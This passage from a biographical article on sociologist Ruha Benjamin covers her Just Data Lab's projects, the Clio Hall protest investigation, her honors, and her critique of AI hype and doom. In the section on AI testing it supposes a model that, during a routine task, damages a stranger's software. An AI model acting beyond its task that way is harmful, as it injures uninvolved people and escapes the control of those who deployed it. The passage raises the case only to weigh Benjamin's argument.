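The policing team worked with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles. The coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities* traces the group's origin to a 2011 campaign against a program that let local police open secret intelligence files on people for harmless behavior, such as taking photographs in public. The coalition also opposes using large collections of data to decide which people and neighborhoods to police.

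In 2020 the students and the coalition investigated whether government tracking of Covid-19 cases could aid predictive policing or the deportation of undocumented immigrants. They focused on Palantir, a data analysis company. That spring the US Department of Health and Human Services had hired Palantir to help run a national pandemic database, and the company already supplied software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

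The team's main product was a "power map", a diagram of connections between organizations, showing Palantir's public and private partnerships. According to the lab's *Policing & Surveillance*, the students also wrote a report explaining the map. They put the map on LittleSis, a public database of ties among powerful people and institutions. Other graphics showed how some government contractors had misused data, and the team added advice on how people could protect themselves.

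The students worried about health as well as privacy, because people who think a clinic will pass on their details may stay away from it. This is close to Benjamin's argument in *People's Science* that institutions have to earn trust. The students had identified a way misuse could happen but had not documented a case. A map of partnerships can show that one company served both health officials and immigration officers, but not that any patient's record passed between them.

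The housing team's partner, the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, documents displacement and tenants' resistance to it through digital maps, oral histories, films and murals. In April 2020, before the students arrived, it responded to the pandemic by releasing an online map of emergency tenant protections and rent strikes, which it describes as a way to help tenants learn their rights (Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, 2021).

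The students worked with the group to make a playbook to help tenants "leverage their power" during the pandemic and an infographic for organizers. The lab's *Housing & Neighborhoods* explains that for the infographic, the students analyzed data the group had already collected and sorted landlords into types. They wanted to show the group's allies how to use the data in the same way.

This project shows most clearly what a partner contributes. The mapping group had data, experience of the problem and a network of organizations that might use the results, none of which a team of undergraduates could have built in one summer. The students supplied time for analysis, writing and design. Of the two products, the method for classifying landlords may have stayed useful longer. Any advice in the playbook about emergency rules would have gone out of date as those rules ended, and the Supreme Court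 struck down the federal ban on evictions in August 2021.

### After the Pandemic Portal

In 2021 the lab began shifting its focus from the pandemic to surveillance and art. That spring it worked with Mijente, a Latino organizing group, and the Immigration Defense Fund. Its list of 19 published projects, on the lab's *Phoenix of Gaza* page, includes work on the face recognition company Clearview AI, digital identity cards and a "digital border wall". The list also has entries for nine of the Portal's ten subjects, but no entry named "work".

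Students also began to propose their own technologies. In *Liberatory Technology and Digital Marronage*, Kenia Hale and Payton Croskey describe research that led to an online repository, a design for a new technology and a zine, a small self-published magazine. "Marronage" refers to enslaved people's escape to form free communities. The zine ended with five principles, including that technology is never neutral and that systemic problems require systemic change. These are close to the starting assumptions of Benjamin's books, so they read more as commitments than as findings. Hale and Croskey were due to present the work at an international STS meeting in Mexico in December 2022.

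The lab ran a program called the Tech Freedom School in 2022 and 2023. The second group of researchers presented its work at a conference of Civics of Technology, a project for teachers who want students to question technology. The announcements on the lab's home page do not describe what the school taught.

Mimi Onuoha became the first artist in residence in June 2021, and Chanika Svetvilas followed in 2022–2023. Svetvilas surveyed Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders with mental health conditions about stigma and their access to care, and based the shapes of 3D-printed prescription bottles on their answers. The work fitted the lab's interest in the people behind the data. Not in Our Town Princeton's *Mindscapes Unveiled, an exhibition by Chanika Svetvilas* dates the final exhibition to 8–27 September 2023. A writer in residence, Carla Bell, ran a storytelling workshop that led to four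 published student pieces in fall 2022.

Some later projects were openly campaigns. A student team investigated New Jersey police departments' contracts with ShotSpotter, a company that sells gunshot detection equipment, and made a zine about them. The lab's *#StopShotSpotter from NJ to Palestine* presents the zine as a tool for building a campaign against the company. Readers can learn from such work which towns have contracts, but they would need another source to assess neutrally whether the equipment helps.

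In 2024 the lab supported *The Phoenix of Gaza XR*, a virtual reality archive of life in Gaza. Naim Aburaddi, who is from Gaza, conceived the project and developed it with Ahlam Muhtaseb, a professor of media studies at Cal State San Bernardino. The archive contains hundreds of images and videos, mostly of historical places before the war destroyed them. The university reports that Muhtaseb received the lab's 2024 summer fellowship and a $10,000 grant to develop the project. According to Middle East Eye, the team later recovered its camera from rubble and asked a local journalist to film some of the same sites again.

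On 5 and 6 December 2024, the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab and its department held an exhibition and symposium on the archive at Princeton. The lab described the project as part of "the longer term struggle for Palestinian liberation", and the student group Students for Justice in Palestine was among the co-sponsors. The archive also has documentary value whatever the viewer's politics, because nobody can film those buildings again.

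### The record since 2025

The symposium is the newest item on the lab's list of projects. In July 2026, the latest dated announcements on its home page were from 2023, and neither page mentioned any activity in 2025 or 2026. Benjamin's 2024–2025 sabbatical, reported in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Professor Ruha Benjamin Named Among 22 MacArthur Fellowship Recipients*, may be part of the reason, although the symposium took place during it and it does not explain the lack of listed activity the following year.

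Two sources weakly suggest that the lab continued. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The IDA B. WELLS Just Data Lab* (2022), a directory entry last modified in April 2025, lists it as active. An undated podcast page, Looks Like New's *How can VR tell the story of genocide?*, describes Aburaddi as a fellow of the lab and a PhD graduate. The symposium's program had listed only bachelor's and master's degrees for Aburaddi, so the podcast is probably from 2025 or later. Neither source describes new research. The lab may have become less active or just stopped updating its website.

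There is also little evidence that people use the lab's resources. A data science blog at Chico State (2022) introduced the lab to students, and Penn State University Libraries' *Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab* lists it in a research guide. These show that teachers and librarians know about the lab, but not whether a tenant used the playbook to negotiate with a landlord or the Los Angeles coalition used the Palantir map in a campaign. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of any of the projects, and the lab does not report downloads or results from its partners.

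The effect on some students is easier to see. Robson arrived at Princeton intending to study molecular biology, changed direction after taking one of Benjamin's courses, and went on to a doctorate in sociology and social policy at Harvard. Masha Miura, who worked on the policing project, said that Benjamin had given her "a lot of hope for what it means to be a student activist". Both accounts come from Princeton's own publications, and the university had reason to choose enthusiastic students. In 2020 Benjamin aimed to mentor 100 students every year, but the lab's later announcements do not include the number who took part.

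## Honors, public statements on AI and present role

Benjamin won a teaching prize at Princeton in 2017. Most of her later honors were for her books or for combining research with activism, as her lab also does.

| Year | Honor | Given for |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | President's Award for Distinguished Teaching, Princeton | Her teaching |
| 2020 | Oliver Cromwell Cox Book Award, from the American Sociological Association's section on racial and ethnic minorities | *Race After Technology*, as antiracist scholarship |
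| 2020 | Brooklyn Public Library's nonfiction prize | *Race After Technology* |
| 2020 | Freedom Scholar award, from the Marguerite Casey Foundation and the Group Health Foundation | Research connected to movements for social justice |
| 2023 | Stowe Prize for Literary Activism | *Viral Justice* |
| 2024 | Honorary doctorate, Spelman College | Her career since graduating there |
| 2024 | MacArthur Fellowship | Her work as a whole |

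The Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies dates the Brooklyn prize to November 2020. According to Princeton University, the Stowe Prize goes to a book that draws attention to a social justice issue in the tradition of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. Its judges, like those for the Cox award, consider a book's purpose as well as its scholarship.

### The MacArthur Fellowship

Benjamin was one of 22 MacArthur Fellows announced on 1 October 2024. Each fellow receives $800,000 over five years and can spend it freely. Leaders in each field nominate candidates anonymously, and an anonymous committee chooses among them. People cannot apply for the fellowship themselves.

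The MacArthur Foundation honored her for "illuminating how technology reflects and reproduces inequality" and for promoting imagination as a means of social change. Its citation covers her work from the stem cell study to the lab, and gives about as much weight to the alternatives she proposes as to her criticism. The committee's discussions are secret, so the citation is the only public explanation of its choice. It summarizes her books approvingly and does not discuss reviewers' earlier objections.

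In Princeton's announcement, the university's president, Christopher Eisgruber, called Benjamin "a strikingly original and creative thinker". The announcement did not quote Benjamin, because she and the university were in a dispute over a student protest held five months earlier.

### The occupation of Clio Hall

In April 2024, students set up an encampment at Princeton and demanded, among other things, that the university sell its investments in companies with business ties to Israel. On 29 April, the fifth day, 13 protesters occupied the graduate school's offices in Clio Hall. Benjamin went in with them as what she called a "faculty observer". She said the students had asked her to come (*Princeton Touted a Professor's MacArthur Award While Also Investigating Her Pro-Palestinian Advocacy*, The Chronicle of Higher Education).

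Rochelle Calhoun, the vice president for campus life, gave the university's account the next day, writing that staff "found themselves surrounded, yelled at, threatened, and ultimately ordered out". Benjamin replied on 1 May in a letter, *Ruha Benjamin and Princeton Faculty Witnesses Speak Out on Clio Hall Sit-In*, which three other professors who had been in the building also signed. By her account, the students were so polite that the person at the front desk asked if they had an appointment, and staff took a minute to finish their emails, packed up and left. "No one yelled," she wrote, and pointed out that Calhoun had not been there.

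Bernstein (2024) reconstructed the evening in *What Really Happened When Protesters Occupied Clio Hall?*, an article for Princeton's alumni magazine based on videos, public statements and interviews with three staff members, who asked for anonymity. Bernstein accepts that the protesters may have entered quietly. But by this account they gave the office staff 60 seconds to leave, counted down, and barricaded the door with a stone-topped table and filing cabinets. Nearly 200 people gathered outside. As officers led staff out, some in the crowd shouted "Shame!" Benjamin's letter suggests that the shouts were aimed at the police, but the staff members thought they were the target.

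Some of the disagreement arises because Benjamin mainly describes the first minutes inside the office, while the staff members mainly describe getting out through the crowd. The countdown is harder to reconcile with Benjamin's letter, which leaves it out. If the staff were given 60 seconds to leave, they did not simply choose to pack up.

Benjamin stayed in the office after the protesters had barricaded it, and spoke to the crowd from a window through a bullhorn. In one video she says she is there as a faculty observer. In another she says, "There are no impartial observers," a line from a 1937 speech by the singer Paul Robeson. Her speeches show that she supported the protest, but not that she planned it. She left shortly before the deadline officers had set, and they then arrested the 13 people who remained.

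### The investigation and its outcome

University officials questioned Benjamin on 27 August 2024. In the most detailed account of their allegations, *Academic Freedom and the Palestine Exception at Princeton* (2026), the historian Joan W. Scott writes that the university accused Benjamin of instigating and joining the occupation, and suggested that she had "coordinated" it with the students. The dean of the faculty told Benjamin that Princeton's rules did not mention observers. Investigators had also asked the arrested students about their professors. One of the students, Aditi Rao, said in The Daily Princetonian's *'Grasping at straws'* (2025) that the investigator had pressed her on whether faculty members had pushed her to take part.

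Benjamin says the MacArthur Foundation phoned her the morning after a tense call with the investigators. When Princeton's communications office asked for her reaction to the award, she recounted this and said she would "celebrate" by going to court to support the arrested students, whose hearing was on the day of the announcement. She told the office to print her account accurately or not quote her at all.

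The office did not quote her, and about 20 minutes after the announcement appeared she posted her answers on X. WHYY's *Princeton professor highlights protest investigation as university celebrates her award* reported that Princeton declined to discuss the posts or the investigation. Leaving her out was one of the two options she had offered the university, and she told The Chronicle that she had expected it to choose that one. She thought it was hypocritical of Princeton to use her award to improve its image, and to advertise its commitment to free expression, while investigating her for supporting a protest.

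The only public report of how the investigation ended comes from Scott, who writes that Princeton put Benjamin on probation for a year. Scott, a strong critic of the university's leadership, does not give the date, terms or formal finding. Princeton has not confirmed the probation.

Another professor's case makes the report plausible. The historian Max Weiss said in *Outspoken Advocate for Palestinians Takes Unusual Path to Professorship* (Bonette, 2025) that the university had put him on probation for holding a class at the encampment. He said the administration had overruled a faculty appeals committee that recommended withdrawing the penalty. The dean of the faculty, Gene Jarrett, said he did not comment on personnel matters, so Princeton's silence about Benjamin is not evidence either way.

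In May 2024, the faculty voted 154 to 136 to recommend amnesty for the students. The university gave the arrested undergraduates 48 months of disciplinary probation and also put graduate students on probation. In June 2025, the prosecutor dropped the trespass charges against all 13 on condition that they apologize in writing and do at least six hours of community service, according to Gilpin (2025), in *Prosecutor Dismisses Charges Against Princeton University Pro-Palestinian Protesters*.

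### Hype and doom

In October 2024, the month of the award, the *Los Angeles Review of Books* published *The New Artificial Intelligentsia*, an essay on AI by Benjamin (2024). It begins with her 2016 talk "Are Robots Racist?" A mathematician in the audience agreed that biased software was an important problem, then assured her that "as AI advances, it will eventually show us how" to solve it. Benjamin was struck by this faith in technology to fix its own faults.

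Benjamin uses the term "artificial intelligentsia" for the people who build and promote AI and present themselves as guides to humanity's future. They say that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is possible, close and dangerous. Benjamin argues that if the public believes all three claims, it may trust the builders with its fate because they seem to understand the danger best. The builders would then gain money and power, and could carry on as before. She thinks companies set up AI safety teams partly for the same reason.

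Benjamin argues that AI is already doing harm. Her examples include software that speeds up the pace of work, face recognition that leads to false arrests, automated rationing of health care, and "smart" weapons. She made the same argument in a Tanner Lecture at Harvard, where she called hype and doom "two sides of the same Bitcoin". The Nerd Reich's *'We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures'*, an enthusiastic post in a newsletter about technology and politics, quotes the line.

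In a lecture at the Singapore Writers Festival on 22 November 2026, Benjamin said that frightening and hopeful stories about technology both assume "technology is in the driver's seat", according to *American scholar Ruha Benjamin on seeding a new reality with AI* (Ong, 2026). Films like *The Terminator* show machines turning on humanity, while many in Silicon Valley predict that technology will create a utopia. The shared assumption is technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own force and society can only adapt. Benjamin thinks this belief suits technology executives, because people who imagine that AI has a will of its own are less likely to question the companies behind it.

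She traced her interest in inequality partly to the Marshall Islands, where she moved with her family at 15. They lived on Kwajalein Atoll in an American military community with golf courses and perfect lawns. She called nearby Ebeye "the ghetto of the Pacific". She said the two places were not parallel universes, because "One requires the other." The memory helps explain why, when someone promises a utopia, she asks who will have to live outside it.

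### Ustopia and "abundant imagination"

Benjamin's alternative to both stories is "ustopia", a word the novelist Margaret Atwood had already coined for a mixture of utopia and dystopia. Benjamin stresses the "us", meaning that people shape the future rather than wait for it. In a lecture notice from the Office of Public Scholarship at Washington University in St. Louis, dystopias are nightmares, utopias are dreams, and ustopias are "what we create together when we are wide awake".

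In Singapore she also proposed another kind of AI, "abundant imagination". She asked people to withdraw from systems that teach false ideas of hierarchy and scarcity, and to protect their imagination from anyone trying to weaken it. She suggested starting with young people's education, and recommended fiction such as Octavia Butler's novels as a way to imagine other futures. She listed assumptions that people should unlearn, including that innovation is the same as social progress and that human nature is selfish.

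The idea is more useful for deciding who should take part in choices about technology than for making those choices. People with abundant imagination could still disagree about whether a hospital should use a particular algorithm, or how much evidence of safety a company should provide before releasing a model.

### The exam algorithm

Benjamin's examples in Singapore included the algorithm that graded A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, when the pandemic stopped students from sitting them in 2020. She said that students from working-class and more diverse schools received lower grades than wealthier, whiter ones.

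Ofqual, the exam regulator, had asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. For most classes, its algorithm then used the school's earlier results to set how many students got each grade, and assigned the grades in order of rank. The algorithm lowered about 39 percent of the teachers' estimates.

Ofqual's figures support Benjamin on class, although the difference was fairly small. For students from the poorest backgrounds, teachers had estimated that 85 percent of grades would be C or higher, and the algorithm reduced this to about 75 percent. For the wealthiest group, the share fell from 89 to 81 percent. The share of A and A* grades also rose more at private schools, by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2 points at state comprehensive schools. One reason is that the algorithm relied on teachers' estimates for very small classes, which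 are more common in private schools, and those estimates tended to be generous.

These figures compare social classes and types of school, so they do not confirm what she said about race. Ofqual reported no evidence that its process had introduced bias, and pointed out that the gaps between groups were similar to those in earlier years. That is a reasonable defense against the charge that the algorithm created a new inequality, but it does not answer Benjamin's charge that such systems reproduce existing inequalities. An outstanding student at a school with poor past results could lose a top grade because nobody there had earned one before.

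The outcome also supports her view that people can refuse a technology. Students protested, and four days after the results came out, the government gave them their teachers' estimates where these were higher.

### What tests of AI models add

The exam algorithm did what its designers designed it to do. Some researchers now worry about AI systems that do things nobody asked for, and they can test models for this without relying on what executives say. For example, independent testers might give a model a routine task and find that it damaged a stranger's software along the way.

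Benjamin's account of who profits from fear of AI could not explain such a result. A company's models may be dangerous even if it gains from saying so. She had argued in *Race After Technology* that software can discriminate without a mind or any intention, and by the same reasoning a model can do damage without a will of its own.

Her argument is more helpful on responsibility. In the imagined case, a company would have trained the model, and the testers would have decided what it could access during the test. Both could have chosen differently, so it would be wrong to blame the damage on technology alone.

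Benjamin's charge of determinism does not fit everyone who warns about AI, either. Brennan explains in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity and wants research on it to stop indefinitely. Someone who demands a halt believes that people can control where the technology goes, and is not asking them to trust the companies. The charge applies better to executives who call AI dangerous and inevitable while continuing to build it.

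Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes a broader criticism, accusing the political left of hating, mocking and ignoring AI. Benjamin does not ignore automated systems, which she has studied for years. But in her essay she treats predictions of much more powerful AI mainly as a way of gaining influence, and leaves open whether they are right.

### The comparison with eugenics

In her essay, Benjamin also connects AI's promoters with eugenics, the movement that tried to "improve" humanity by controlling who could have children. She uses the word more broadly, to mean values that treat some people's futures as worth more than others'. In her view, the promoters imagine a future for "a small sliver" of humanity and leave everyone else to survive on an overheating planet.

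The philosopher Émile Torres, who says Benjamin's work deeply influenced them, has developed a related argument with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. The two coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs found in Silicon Valley, and they trace those beliefs to eugenics. The group includes transhumanism, which favors using technology to enhance humans, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

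Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* criticizes Torres and Gebru, not Benjamin. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the TESCREAL beliefs as if they held them all. For example, Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cause deaths. Brennan accepts that the two men share some assumptions, including that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future.

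Brennan's objection is a problem for Benjamin wherever she writes about "AI evangelists" as a single group with one set of values. Because the objection is to the grouping, it does not apply to her criticism of any particular person who ranks human lives by intelligence. To make the charge of eugenics convincing, Benjamin would have to show it person by person, from what each has said or done.

### Position in December 2026

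Benjamin still held the Alexander Stewart 1886 Professorship at Princeton when she spoke in Singapore in late November 2026. Notices for her lectures that year also called her the founding director of the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab. In June she gave an online lecture for a summer institute on digital culture at the University of Michigan. She was also scheduled to give the Parker Lecture on ethics in telecommunications in Washington on 10 September, according to UCC Media Justice Ministry's *Dr. Ruha Benjamin, Journalist Richard Prince to Headline 44th Annual Parker Lecture*. The ministry, part of the United Church of Christ, campaigns on media and technology.

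WHYY reported in October 2024 that Benjamin was using her sabbatical to finish a book. The ministry's June 2026 announcement lists nothing by her more recent than *Imagination*.
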